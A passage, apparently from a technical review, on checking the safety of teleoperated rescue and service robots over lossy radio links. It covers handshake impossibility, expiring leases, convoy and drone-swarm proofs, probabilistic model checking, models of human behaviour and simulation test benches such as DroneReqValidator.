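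If a modelled link can drop every message, no requirement that depends on a message arriving can hold, so engineers can limit the losses in the model. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), a paper on vehicle convoys, uses a link that loses a fixed number of messages between any two that arrive, while the receiver keeps acting on the last value it received. If one message is sent each second and four are lost each time, the receiver gets a new value every five seconds. A model checker can cover more cases by allowing up to four losses in a row, in any pattern. Either way, the limit is an assumption about the radio, and it may not hold in places such as a concrete stairwell.

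Message passing is also a common source of design errors. *TraceFix* (2026) describes a system that uses counterexamples to repair software agents' coordination rules. Of its 48 tasks, those with many message channels or counters needed most of the repairs and had larger search spaces, while those in which agents only lock and release shared resources generally needed no repairs.

### Why no handshake settles who is in control

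If a link never lost more than four messages in a row, sending five copies of a message would always get at least one through. Without such a guarantee, the robot and operator face the Two Generals problem. Halpern and Moses prove, by induction on the number of messages delivered, that this problem has no solution.

Suppose an operator is driving and wants to hand control to the robot. Either both must switch or neither, and the robot must not switch unless it has received a message about the plan. At least one message must therefore arrive before the handover can happen.

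Now assume that *k* delivered messages are not enough but that *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message gets no reply to it and cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender switches in either case. Since both sides always switch together, the receiver must switch too, even if the last message is lost. Then *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no finite number of messages is enough, and adding another confirmation only changes which message is last.

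*Jam-X* (2012) describes the same difficulty for two wireless devices that must agree despite radio interference. *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication* (2021) states the result for deterministic protocols, in which the same messages always lead to the same actions. Random choices or many repetitions can make disagreement unlikely, but a requirement that begins with "always" rules out even unlikely exceptions. If an engineer gives a model checker a fixed handshake that can lead to a switch over the lossy link above, it will find a sequence in which only one side switches.

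The proof does not rule out certainty on one side, which is enough for the medic once the robot has confirmed that it has stopped. It is harder when a robot has control and stops communicating, because the operator's order to hand control back may never arrive, and neither may the robot's reply.

### Authority that expires

The practical answer is to grant control only for a limited time, under a permission that computer scientists call a lease. The station might let the robot drive itself for 10 seconds and keep renewing the lease. If no renewal arrives, the robot stops when the lease runs out. The station does not need a message confirming that the robot has stopped, because it can wait until the lease has run out.

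Tan, Wang and colleagues prove in *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking* that leases can keep several devices safe no matter how many messages the radio loses. Their main example is laser surgery on the throat. The ventilator must stop supplying oxygen at least 3 seconds before the laser fires and must not resume until 1.5 seconds after the laser stops, or the patient's windpipe could catch fire. It also must not pause for too long, or the patient could suffocate. A supervising computer first gives the ventilator a lease to pause, then gives the laser a lease to fire.

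The proof holds for any times that meet seven conditions. With the times in the example, the ventilator takes 3 seconds to prepare, pauses for 35 seconds and stays paused for another 6 while it gets ready to resume, so its pause lasts until second 44. The laser may receive its permission up to 3 seconds later than the ventilator. It then prepares for 10 seconds, fires for at most 20 and needs up to 1.5 to switch off, so it is off by second 34.5. Both devices return to their safe states in the right order even if every message after the permissions is lost.

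The researchers also tried this with three computers in place of the equipment, a volunteer who breathed as a display indicated, and a Wi-Fi transmitter that interfered with the radio. Two half-hour trials with leases had no violations. The laser fired 19 times in each, and an expiring lease switched it off 5 times in one trial and 3 times in the other. Two trials without leases had 4 and 3 violations, although the laser fired only 11 and 12 times.

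Staying safe over a very bad radio link caused delays. In simulations with half of all packets lost, the ventilator sometimes resumed 31 seconds later than it would have with a perfect link. A competing method, in which the supervisor contacts every device 20 times a second and sends it a plan for the next few moments, reduced the longest extra wait to 0.7 seconds. But in a second example, with 12 pairs of devices, that method used up to 92 per cent of the available radio time, compared with 6 per cent for leases.

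Leases depend on clocks. Tan and colleagues compare times measured by different devices, but their seven conditions don't account for clocks that run at different speeds. This hardly matters in the surgery example, because the laser is off 3.5 seconds before the ventilator starts preparing to resume. The clocks would have to differ by about 10 per cent to use up that margin, and ordinary quartz clocks are usually accurate to about a hundredth of a per cent. A timer that freezes while its computer is overloaded would be a bigger danger.

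*T-Lease* (2021) gives the general condition that the granter must have a lease on record for as long as the holder has a valid one. Suppose the robot requests 10 seconds of control and counts them from the moment it sends the request. The station can only grant the request afterwards, so a slow grant can only shorten the robot's time. If each clock may run up to 1 per cent fast or slow, the robot's lease ends at most 10 / 0.99 = 10.1 seconds after the request. The station must then count to 10.1 × 1.01, or about 10.2 seconds, after its last grant, and add the robot's braking time before it sends the medic in. If the robot instead counted from the arrival of the grant, a message that ROS 2 had stored during an outage could start it driving long after the station had finished counting.

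A lease also needs a safe state to fall back to. Tan and colleagues assume that everyone is safe when all the devices are in their safe states. A ground robot can often stop, but *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that a remotely driven car may have no automation on board to continue driving safely when the connection fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a British standard that requires enough self-driving ability to bring the vehicle to a safe condition when the link degrades or fails. The paper also describes a proposal to keep a corridor in front of the vehicle clear so that it always has room to brake.

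*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) states that if the robot fails to hand control to a person, it must stay in a safe state and alert the operator. The alert may travel over the link that has just failed, so the operator's station should also raise an alarm when messages stop.

A controller's proof that its current command is safe can also go out of date while the controller computes the next one. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) turns such a proof into a time budget. The whole system is then safe if, before each budget runs out, it can hand over safely to the next command or switch to a fallback that engineers have checked in advance.

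### Moving vehicles and lost messages

A convoy at motorway speed cannot wait for a lease to expire. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) gives a proof for this case that allows for messages arriving late, in the wrong order or not at all.

Every tenth of a second, each vehicle simulates its next planned move followed by full braking, assuming that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can at the same moment. If the simulated vehicle stops without a collision, the real one makes the move. Otherwise, a fallback controller looks for a gentler alternative that passes the same test. If it finds none, the vehicle still has the full-braking plan from the previous step, which it has already checked. A vehicle that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe unless another driver cuts in.

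Messages only allow the vehicles to drive closer together. A vehicle that has received no message assumes that the one in front can brake at 12 metres per second squared. Leaving aside reaction time, slope and drag, a truck that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is driving at 25 metres per second then needs a gap of about 36 metres. If the truck in front has reported that it can brake at no more than 6, a gap of about 10 metres is enough. Losing that message makes the gap 26 metres longer than necessary but does not cause a crash.

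The vehicles may also agree to brake less hard than they could, and later change the limit. A truck that wants to raise its limit asks the one behind for permission. The follower drops back if necessary, updates the limit it assumes for the truck in front, and only then sends a confirmation. The truck in front keeps to the old limit until the confirmation arrives. If the confirmation is lost, the follower expects harder braking than the truck in front will use, which is safe. Vehicles use timestamps to discard outdated messages. Mair and Althoff prove that the follower never underestimates how hard the vehicle in front may brake. The trucks may hold different values as long as the follower's is the more cautious, so the Two Generals problem does not arise.

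The researchers proved this by hand, without enumerating states, and it holds for convoys of any length. They also simulated convoys of two and five vehicles. No collisions occurred, and every planning step took less than 80 of the 100 milliseconds available.

Another requirement depends more heavily on the radio. When a collision is imminent, perhaps because another driver cut in, the vehicle sends an alert with the expected position of the crash. A following vehicle that receives the alert must stop before that point or brake fully. Under the formal definitions, a vehicle that never receives the alert satisfies the requirement automatically. It might still hit the wreck, because a crash can stop the vehicle ahead faster than braking can.

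Drones can avoid some of this dependence by watching each other. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) proves that simulated drones always keep a minimum distance, for every swarm size and however many fail or join along the way. At each step, two drones within sensing range both restrict their next moves so that they stay far enough apart. Two drones outside that range cannot come too close in a single step, because the range is large enough to allow for their top speed and for measurement errors. The proof doesn't rely on radio messages, so lost packets cannot invalidate it, but smoke that hides one drone from another could.

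Researchers rarely test such assumptions on real swarms. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers on controlling or verifying groups of robots and found that 8 per cent included outdoor experiments, and only 1 per cent included outdoor experiments with more than three drones. They flew eight drones together outdoors. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast that box to the others. Any drone that received a box overlapping its own took avoiding action. No drones collided, and a check took about half a second, most of it spent on the broadcast.

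If a broadcast gets lost, the receiving drone has no box to compare with its own. It can recover from a single loss when the next box arrives, but it takes no action to avoid a neighbour whose radio has failed. The trucks in the convoy can assume worst-case behaviour from a silent vehicle because their sensors detect it. A drone that detects its neighbours only by radio would have to treat any missing broadcast as a possible collision, and on a poor link it would spend much of its time avoiding distant drones.

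## Calculated probabilities of success and failure

No proof can guarantee that a stop order arrives in time over a radio that can lose any message, whether the radio loses half its messages or one in a billion. People cause the same difficulty, since an operator who usually answers in five seconds may occasionally take a minute. Leases and worst-case assumptions can still keep a robot safe, but they cannot ensure that its mission succeeds, because a robot that stops whenever its lease runs out may never reach the casualty.

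Engineers can instead require a minimum probability. The rule that a mountain-rescue search must begin within ten minutes would become:

`P(eventually[0,600] search_started) ≥ 0.95`

To calculate a probability, an engineer has to add numbers to the model, such as the share of messages the radio loses and how often the pilot is slow to test the controls. The same kind of model can give the probability that a robot breaches a limit, for example that a drone runs out of battery before it gets home.

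### Three attempts over a bad link

Suppose a link loses 20 per cent of messages and a robot sends an alert three times. If each attempt fails independently, all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so at least one gets through 99.2 per cent of the time. But if the losses come from outages long enough to cover all three attempts, repeating the alert doesn't help, and it gets through only 80 per cent of the time. The loss rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer who has measured only that rate can't tell which figure applies.

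On many real links, one failed attempt probably makes the next failure more likely but not certain. A simple model has two states, up and down. Suppose the link is down 20 per cent of the time, and a link that is down at one attempt is still down at the next with probability 0.9. All three attempts to send an alert then fail with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, so the alert gets through about 84 per cent of the time. If the robot waits twenty times as long between attempts, the alert gets through almost 99 per cent of the time, because most outages end before the next try. The engineer therefore needs to know how long outages last in order to choose the interval.

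Whether failures are independent also matters when several robots share a link. Suppose each of five drones has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its task. If they fail independently, all five finish 77 per cent of the time, and the chance that none does is about 3 in 10 million. If they can fail only because their shared base station fails, all five finish 95 per cent of the time and none does in the other 5 per cent. A team that sends five drones so that at least one will get through would greatly underestimate the risk of losing all five if it wrongly assumed independence.

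Safeguards can also fail together. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) refers to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection is a barrier with holes. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance of an accident only if the layers fail independently. The operator's video and the kill switch do not fail independently if they use the same radio, because a radio fault can disable both.

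### Exact answers and sampled ones

Exact probabilistic model checking turns a model into equations. For example, suppose a robot tries to report that it has stopped. On each attempt, the report arrives with probability 0.8, the link loses it and the robot tries again with probability 0.15, and the battery dies with probability 0.05. If *x* is the probability that the report eventually arrives, then *x* = 0.8 + 0.15*x*, so *x* is about 0.94. A tool such as PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, builds an equation like this for every state and solves the equations together. If the model leaves a choice open, such as which order the operator gives, the tool can calculate the lowest and highest probabilities over all choices.

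A model that leaves out error recovery can greatly underestimate a robot's chance of success. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* mentions that people informally put human performance at 95 per cent for a given task, and it questions benchmarks that look at a single moment. At 95 per cent per step, a ten-step job succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the robot or its operator notices every error and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 98 per cent.

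Exact checking has to cover every state, so it runs into state explosion. Statistical model checking avoids this by running the model many times with random events and counting how often the requirement holds. The number of runs depends on how accurate the answer must be. If *p* is the true probability and the *N* runs are independent, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share differs from *p* by ε or more to at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). Requiring this chance to be no more than δ gives:

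*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error ε of 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. Dividing this by 2ε², or 0.0008, gives 4,612 runs after rounding up. The formula does not include the number of states, so 4,612 runs are enough for a model of any size, although each run may take longer in a larger model. Halving the error to 0.01 roughly quadruples the number of runs to 18,445. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent while keeping the error at 0.02 increases it only to 6,623.

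An error of two percentage points hardly matters for a mission that should succeed nine times in ten, but it is far too large for an accident that should happen less than once in 100,000 missions. Plain sampling would need about 300,000 runs without an accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the accident is that rare. Sampling also needs a probability for every choice, such as which of two actions the operator takes, because each simulated run has to pick one. An exact checker can analyse the model with such choices left open.

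*AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to complete ROS 2 control systems. The tool translates state machines, behaviour trees (diagrams that determine what the robot tries next) and the messages between programs into a network of Markov decision processes, models in which each available action leads to the next state with a known probability. A robot that depends on radio and people needs support for more complex environments, which is still future work.

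### A robot that walks with patients

One research group has used sampling to study robots that accompany hospital patients. In the group's early model, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, had a robot lead a patient along an endless corridor. Fatigue runs from 0 (rested) to 1 (exhausted). It rises as 1 − e^(−λ*t*) while the patient walks and falls as e^(−μ*t*) during rest, where *t* is the time in seconds since the walk or rest began. The researchers set both rates to 0.005, which they equate with exhaustion after about 15 minutes of non-stop walking. (The formula gives 0.989 at that point and never quite reaches 1, so the moment of exhaustion depends on rounding.)

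The robot in this model starts and stops at random, regardless of the patient. The chance that the patient passes out while the robot is moving is negligible for the first five minutes but exceeds 90 per cent after two hours. The researchers suggested a robot that stops when the patient gets too tired.

Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, built that and much more. Fatigue now carries over from one walk to the next. If *F*₀ is the fatigue at the start of a walk or rest, then:

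walking: *F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−λ*t*)

resting: *F* = *F*₀e^(−ρ*t*)

With the earlier rate of 0.005 for both walking and resting, five minutes of walking raises a rested patient's fatigue to 0.78. Two minutes of rest lowers it to 0.43, and another five minutes of walking raises it to 0.87. Each time a person starts walking or resting, the model draws a new rate from a normal distribution that depends on age and health. Earlier experiments with people found that a normal distribution fits such rates well.

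People in the model behave unpredictably. When the robot's controller tells someone to start or stop walking, the person obeys with a fixed probability. The person also starts or stops without instruction if a random number, drawn at every sensor reading, is high enough. The controller halts the robot if the person falls too far behind and advises a tired person to rest. The model also includes random message delays and a battery that drains along a measured curve. A mission succeeds if the robot completes all its services in time, and fails if its battery runs flat or someone becomes fully exhausted.

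The researchers compared the model's predictions with 337 runs of a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a university building. In one task the robot led a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard, and in another it followed an elderly, sick person along the same route. The table shows the probability of finishing within each of several time limits.

| Task | Time limit | Model | Runs with the robot |
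|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 75 s | 95 ± 5% | 95 ± 5% |
| Robot leads | 50 s | 81 ± 5% | 80 ± 7% |
| Robot leads | 40 s | 43 ± 5% | 50 ± 10% |
| Robot leads | 34 s | 24 ± 5% | 25 ± 8% |
| Robot follows | 50 s | 95 ± 5% | 95 ± 5% |
| Robot follows | 38 s | 68 ± 5% | 66 ± 9% |
| Robot follows | 35 s | 41 ± 5% | 40 ± 9% |
| Robot follows | 33 s | 22 ± 5% | 21 ± 7% |

In a third task, the robot started with a nearly empty battery. The model predicted that it would always fail, and it failed in all 107 runs.

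Each of the model's figures took between 29 and 395 simulated runs, while the formula above would require 738 for an error of 0.05. The tool, Uppaal, needs fewer because it recalculates the uncertainty as it goes and stops once the range is narrow enough, which happens sooner when nearly all runs end the same way. The "95 ± 5%" in the model column means a range from 90 to 100 per cent, the result of 29 successes in 29 runs.

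The close match is limited evidence because the real robot moved through the building but reacted to simulated people. Their behaviour came from scripts that the researchers had generated from the same model they were testing, although a researcher could intervene with the keyboard. The comparison therefore supports the model of the robot, its battery and its messages. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that the model of human behaviour still needs experiments with real people.

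The group also modelled longer missions with doctors and patients. In the largest, a robot served two doctors and two patients, and the frailer patient's fatigue peaked at about 0.60. When the researchers changed the order so that this patient arrived first and could rest longer in the waiting room, the peak fell to 0.38. The other patient's peak stayed near 0.3, and the chance of finishing within 1,300 seconds rose from 42 to 56 per cent. The researchers made only five runs with the robot for each of the original long missions. For one mission, they calculated a 71 per cent chance of success and the robot succeeded in three of the five runs (60 per cent), a result compatible with any true rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

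*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) adds human mistakes such as acting too early, leaving out a step or coming too close to the robot. The designer sets how likely each mistake is, for example to represent an inattentive person. If someone ignores an instruction, the controller repeats it, and the person heeds it each time with the same probability *p*. The chance of ignoring *k* instructions in a row is therefore (1 − *p*)^*k*. Like the calculation for three radio messages, this assumes that the attempts are independent, but a nurse who missed the first instruction because of a noisy pump will probably miss the second as well.

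These models suit a hospital better than a collapsed building, because they need a floor plan in advance and the group excludes teleoperated robots from its scope.

### Live predictions for a swarm operator

A program that calculates the chance of success during a mission can use what has actually happened, whereas an engineer working beforehand has to guess how the mission will unfold. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues built such a program for a person supervising simulated delivery drones. It reads the drones' positions, their batteries and the remaining deliveries, builds a new model and uses PRISM to estimate the chance of completing the mission. The operator sees the result as a percentage, coloured from green to red.

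The model is coarse, dividing the area into rings around the base and each battery's charge into four levels. Even so, with five deliveries in the nearest ring, it has about 1,100 states for one drone, 270 million for four and 12 billion for five. Exact checking took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. Statistical model checking took no more than a second for four, and in 100 trials for each number of drones, its answer was always within 2 per cent of the exact one. This difference measures only sampling error, since both methods used the same model.

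Before making a decision, the operator can also use the program to see how the chance of success would change with another drone or without recharging. The program can also compare the benefit of faster drones with the extra battery charge they use.

Gu and colleagues calculate the chance that all current deliveries succeed by multiplying the drones' individual chances, assuming that each drone succeeds or fails independently. A gust that brings down one drone may well bring down its neighbours, so the result could be very inaccurate in bad weather.

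A more immediate problem was that the model overestimated the chance of a drone finishing a movement very quickly. It gives each movement a rate λ, and the chance of completing it within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If a leg of the flight takes 60 seconds on average, this formula gives the drone an 8 per cent chance of finishing it within 5 seconds, which no real drone could do. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), Abioye, Hunt and colleagues found in preliminary studies that the drones' timing did not follow this pattern. They split each movement into four shorter steps, keeping the same average total time, which reduces the chance of finishing the 60-second leg within 5 seconds to about 0.04 per cent.

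They also tested whether the predictions help people. Volunteers recruited online had six minutes to deliver 40 parcels with three to ten drones, and using more drones cost more money. The display showed an estimated completion time, defined as the time by which the model gave a 99 per cent chance of success, and how it would change with one drone more or fewer. In one experiment, 46 of 60 people finished in time with the predictions, compared with 29 of 60 without them.

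In another experiment, with 60 different people, the researchers replaced the model's predictions with random ones, always between 200 and 400 seconds in the future. Again 46 of 60 finished in time, compared with 25 without any prediction. People who saw either kind of prediction used more drones for much of the mission, so perhaps any display that makes operators worry about lateness helps them finish in time. Accuracy may matter more for cost. With the model's predictions, 35 people finished in time and within 10 per cent of the budget, compared with 25 people given random ones, but these were different groups. The researchers had also removed unexpected drone losses to spare the volunteers stress, so the study did not test predictions about the kind of failure that would worry a rescue team most.

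### Where the numbers about people come from

A model of a drone can use measured speeds and battery curves. Engineers can choose from several kinds of model for the person supervising the drone, and *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviews them.

Task models break a job into steps, as the mountain-rescue analysis did. They make the person's role clear, but they usually describe only correct behaviour and are hard to reuse for another job. Cognitive models represent memory, goals and beliefs, so they can reproduce an operator who trusts the robot too much or thinks it is in a different mode. They are also so large that engineers must simplify them heavily before a model checker can handle them.

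Methods from human reliability analysis, such as THERP, HEART and CREAM, assign probabilities to types of human error. Askarpour notes that models built with these methods depend strongly on the case they were built for. Machine learning can extract probabilities from recordings, but large, reliable datasets are scarce. GPS and cameras may record someone crossing a room but not how that person hands an object to a gripper, which is what matters for safety.

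Some of the parameters in the hospital models are guesses, and reporting a probability to two decimal places disguises this. Experiments support the general shape of the fatigue curve, but not the assumed chances of a person obeying or wandering off, and small changes in those chances have large effects. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each reading and the sensor reports once a second, the chance of an unplanned stop within a minute is 45 per cent. At 2 per cent per reading, it is 70 per cent.

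Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different values to show how the result changes. It can also identify the threshold that an uncertain value must reach, which an experiment can then test. Suppose a mission needs a message to arrive, which happens 99.2 per cent of the time, and then a prompt reply from the supervisor. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the supervisor must reply promptly at least 95.8 per cent of the time. An experiment only has to establish whether the reply rate is above that threshold. But if message losses are not independent, because the link fails in outages, and only 80 per cent of messages arrive, the mission cannot reach 95 per cent even if the supervisor always replies promptly. Varying only the supervisor's reply rate would not reveal this, so the analysis must also vary the assumptions about independence.

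A comparison between two designs is often more reliable than the probability calculated for either one, because it can hold even when the guessed values are wrong. In the hospital model, a longer rest lowers fatigue at any positive recovery rate, so sending the frail patient to the waiting room first is probably sensible even if the predicted peak of 0.38 is wrong.

Engineers can also leave unknown human behaviour unspecified in the model. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) started from a table of human behaviour in the form used in reinforcement learning, with a learned value for each action in each situation. They converted the table into a Markov decision process, leaving the person's choice open wherever the table did not determine it. They then used PRISM to search for the robot's best strategy in a two-player game between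 the robot and the person. If the analysis uses the worst case wherever data are missing, the result does not depend on invented numbers, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

The remaining option is to collect data. Lestingi and colleagues did this for the battery by fitting its curve to three full cycles of discharging and recharging. When they tested the curve on a fourth cycle, the largest error was about half a percentage point. For people, *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, 2024) describes an algorithm that learns an updated model of human behaviour from field data. The designer can then repeat the analysis.

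Collecting such data from people is slow. The formula for simulated runs requires 4,612 independent observations to estimate, within two percentage points, how often operators obey an instruction. Even an estimate within ten points requires 185. A computer can produce that many runs in minutes, but a fire brigade may hold only a few exercises a year. Giving one operator 185 instructions in an afternoon would not solve the problem, because the responses would reflect that operator's habits and mood that day.

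## Tests in simulation with failing links and simulated people

Engineers can also run the robot's actual software in simulation to find programming errors that the simplified model used in a proof would leave out. These tests cover only the situations that engineers or their tools choose, and the simulated ground, weather, radio and people are only as realistic as the programs that imitate them.

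### The parts of a test bench

*Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) adapted a method from microchip design to robots that work beside people. Its test bench has four parts around the robot's software. A generator produces the tests. For a rescue robot, one test might be "the operator orders the robot forward, then the link drops for eight seconds". A driver turns each test into the signals the software would receive on a real robot, using a physics simulator to calculate how the robot moves and what its sensors detect. Checkers record whether each requirement held. A coverage collector records what the tests have exercised, so engineers can direct new tests at what remains untested.

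A checker needs more results than "pass" and "fail". If the link is never lost during a run, the run satisfies the rule "when the link is lost, the robot stops" without testing it. The bench therefore records separate results for runs that did not trigger the check and runs that ended before the check was complete.

Engineers measure test coverage in several ways. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run, requirement coverage is the share of checks they trigger, and situation coverage is the share of listed combinations of circumstances they include. Tests can run every line and trigger every check without combining a lost link with a person in the robot's path.

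### Simulated people

Suppose a robot releases an object only after a person gives five signals in the right order. A test generator that picks each signal at random from eight produces that sequence on average once in 8^5 = 32,768 attempts. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had this problem with a robot that hands objects to a person. None of their 200 random tests reached the code that releases the object, even though half had the correct opening moves built in. Four tests derived from a model of the interaction triggered all five checks.

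*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) describes tests in which simulated people have beliefs, goals and plans. A person who wants a table leg asks for it, then either waits and takes it or gets bored and leaves. Changing the person's beliefs produces different behaviour that still makes sense. The researchers compared 160 of these tests with 160 random tests and 160 from a model checker. The person asked for all four legs and was ready to take at least one in 24 tests from each of the two model-based methods, but in none of the random tests. Only two tests exposed breaches of the rule for a person who is not ready, and both used the simulated people with beliefs and goals.

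Random behaviour was much better at exposing a different fault, in which the robot closed its gripper too near the person's hand. This happened in 31 of the random tests, compared with 4 of the goal-driven ones and 2 from the model checker, probably because people who follow the procedure seldom have a hand in the wrong place. A test bench therefore needs both sensible and erratic simulated people.

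In a second study, a home robot shared a flat with a person and a small dog, and all three methods exposed its main faults. The robot fell over when it hit the dog and could not get up. Its motion control also did not enforce the speed limit.

If a robot is operated over a radio link, the simulated operator should also react to faults in the link. A real operator whose video freezes might send "stop" twice, keep driving from memory, or wait. Araiza-Illan and colleagues generated each test before the run, so their simulated people could not change plans when the robot did something unexpected.

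A language model could supply the simulated person's reactions. An engineer could give it a role, such as a tired operator who distrusts the robot, and update its input with what the operator's screen shows. This would be most useful for testing spoken commands, because a fixed script covers few of the ways people phrase an order. The model's reactions would not show how often real operators behave in each way. The test bench would also have to add human reaction times and record the model's answers so that engineers could replay a failed test.

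Other simulations cover whole rescue teams. In *Designing and Verifying Computational Models for Human-agent Teamwork in Future Cities*, Konios and Goncharov used the RoboCup Rescue Simulator, which represents a damaged city with trapped civilians, spreading fires and blocked roads. They added drones that search buildings and robots that clear debris. A simulated police officer assigned the tasks. On a map of Kobe, the drones found more than 80 per cent of trapped civilians in the central districts within ten time steps, compared with about 40 per cent for ground police alone. On a map of San Francisco, which has denser streets, the robots cleared 1.5 blockages per step instead of 2.3, and survival was 12 per cent lower after 40 steps.

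The researchers credit verified negotiation between people and machines for the improvement over manual coordination. However, the ground police had no drones, so the faster search may only show that drones help. All the people were simulated, and the chapter does not give the number of runs. The researchers also checked a separate model of the teamwork and found that every detection eventually reaches the police officer's task list and every assigned robot eventually reaches its site. These properties would be false if a message could be permanently lost or a robot could get stuck, so the model must leave out both possibilities.

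### DroneReqValidator

Drone developers often judge a simulated flight by watching it. Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, built DroneReqValidator so that developers could test their own flight software against written pass criteria. To decide which conditions it should simulate, they looked at scientific papers and six public collections of drone incidents, including reports by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and Britain's AAIB. They sorted the conditions into six groups:

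- *Location and terrain*: drones have hit a hot-air balloon in Idaho, a construction crane in Kent and a mountain in Colorado.
- *Satellite positioning*: a drone that loses GPS, or receives too few satellites, may crash.
- *Communication*: the pilot loses the link because of distance, an obstacle or interference.
- *Weather and light*: wind blows drones off course, and rain or darkness impairs their vision software.
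- *Human interaction*: pilots act recklessly, lack training or struggle with a confusing display. One of the team's own drones swung up and down during take-off, and the operator would have needed an impossibly complex series of actions to regain control before it fell.
- *Sensors and hardware*: batteries and motors fail, or magnetic interference disturbs the compass.

The researchers started from problems already known from the literature and used the incidents to fill in the details. The incident collections probably overlap, and they omit flights without incidents, so they cannot show how often each problem occurs.

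A developer using the platform chooses a real location, the wind, the time of day and the number of drones, then sets limits such as a minimum distance between drones. The platform flies the developer's software in a detailed 3D world and reports which limits the software broke. It can also vary the conditions automatically, which is called fuzzing. For wind, it raises the speed exponentially between tests, up to the developer's maximum. If a drone passes at 16 miles per hour and fails at 32, it starts to fail somewhere between those speeds. Four more tests, each halving the remaining range, would locate that point to within 1 mile per hour, assuming that a drone that fails in one wind also fails in every stronger one.

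Agrawal and colleagues tried the platform on two missions of their own emergency-response drone system. In the first, several drones photographed people at an active airbase from various distances and angles. The drones had to stay 10 metres apart and away from the runway and other closed areas. The platform correctly failed one simulated flight that crossed a temporary no-fly zone.

The second was a public search-and-rescue demonstration with a fire department's water-rescue team at a crowded beach in August 2022. Four drones had to search for a lost child and be able to complete the mission in winds of 15 miles per hour. In simulation, a drone passed at about 23 miles per hour but failed at 30, when the wind blew it out over the lake.

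The researchers included tests that they expected to fail. The results show that the checkers detect known breaches, but are weaker evidence that the platform finds unsuspected faults. The researchers also assumed that the simulated drones respond to wind as the real ones do.

Five software engineers with 2 to 13 years of experience then tried the platform for about half an hour each. They rated the ease of setting up a test between 3 and 5 out of 5, and the ease of reading the report 4 or 5. Some wanted a map showing where the drones were, and one disliked copying coordinates from Google Maps. The engineers came from the researchers' own network, and the study did not measure whether they found more faults with the platform than with other tools.

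The prototype could not simulate the failures that matter most for a robot on a radio link. Agrawal and colleagues had not yet built in wireless failures, loss of satellites or any other fault injection (deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds), although the written plans for both missions specify "light" radio interference. Passing the beach test therefore does not show what the drones would do after losing the link.

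*DroneReqValidator* (Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal, 2023) describes the tool at a later stage, when it had four maps, including a detailed one of Chicago, and settings for location, weather, time of day and sensors. The paper mentions no settings for the radio link. Mismatched elevation data sometimes made drones fly below the ground. With 20 drones, the computer's main processor could not keep up, which slowed the drawing of the scene. The team was working on running the tests automatically after every change to a drone's software.

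### Simulating the robot and the radio together

The simplest way to inject a link fault is to block all messages for a while. This is enough to check whether a robot turns back after five seconds without a message. A poor but working link is harder to simulate, and robot simulators usually add a fixed delay or none at all.

Simulating every message with the same delay can hide the cases that cause accidents. Suppose messages take 0.1 seconds on average and a robot moves at 2 metres a second. With a fixed delay, the robot always travels 20 centimetres before a stop order arrives. But the average would be the same if 99 per cent of messages took 0.05 seconds and the rest took about 5 seconds. One stop order in a hundred would arrive after the robot had travelled about 10 metres, and no test with the fixed delay would reveal this.

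Drawing a random delay for each message treats delays as independent, but on a real link a full queue can easily delay ten reports in a row. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* how this happens when robots share a 5G base station. Every half millisecond, the station selects which robots may transmit, and messages wait in a queue until their robot's turn. Each robot's delay therefore depends on what the others send. A robot programmed to send more reports when its reports arrive late could lengthen its own queue.

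Researchers measured the age of the newest report delivered from each robot, since a controller has to act on that report. They then replaced the simulated network with delays sampled independently from those the network had produced. The individual delays were realistic, but the tail of the age distribution, which represents unusually old reports, was about three times too light. A test with independent delays would therefore underestimate how often a controller has to work with very old information.

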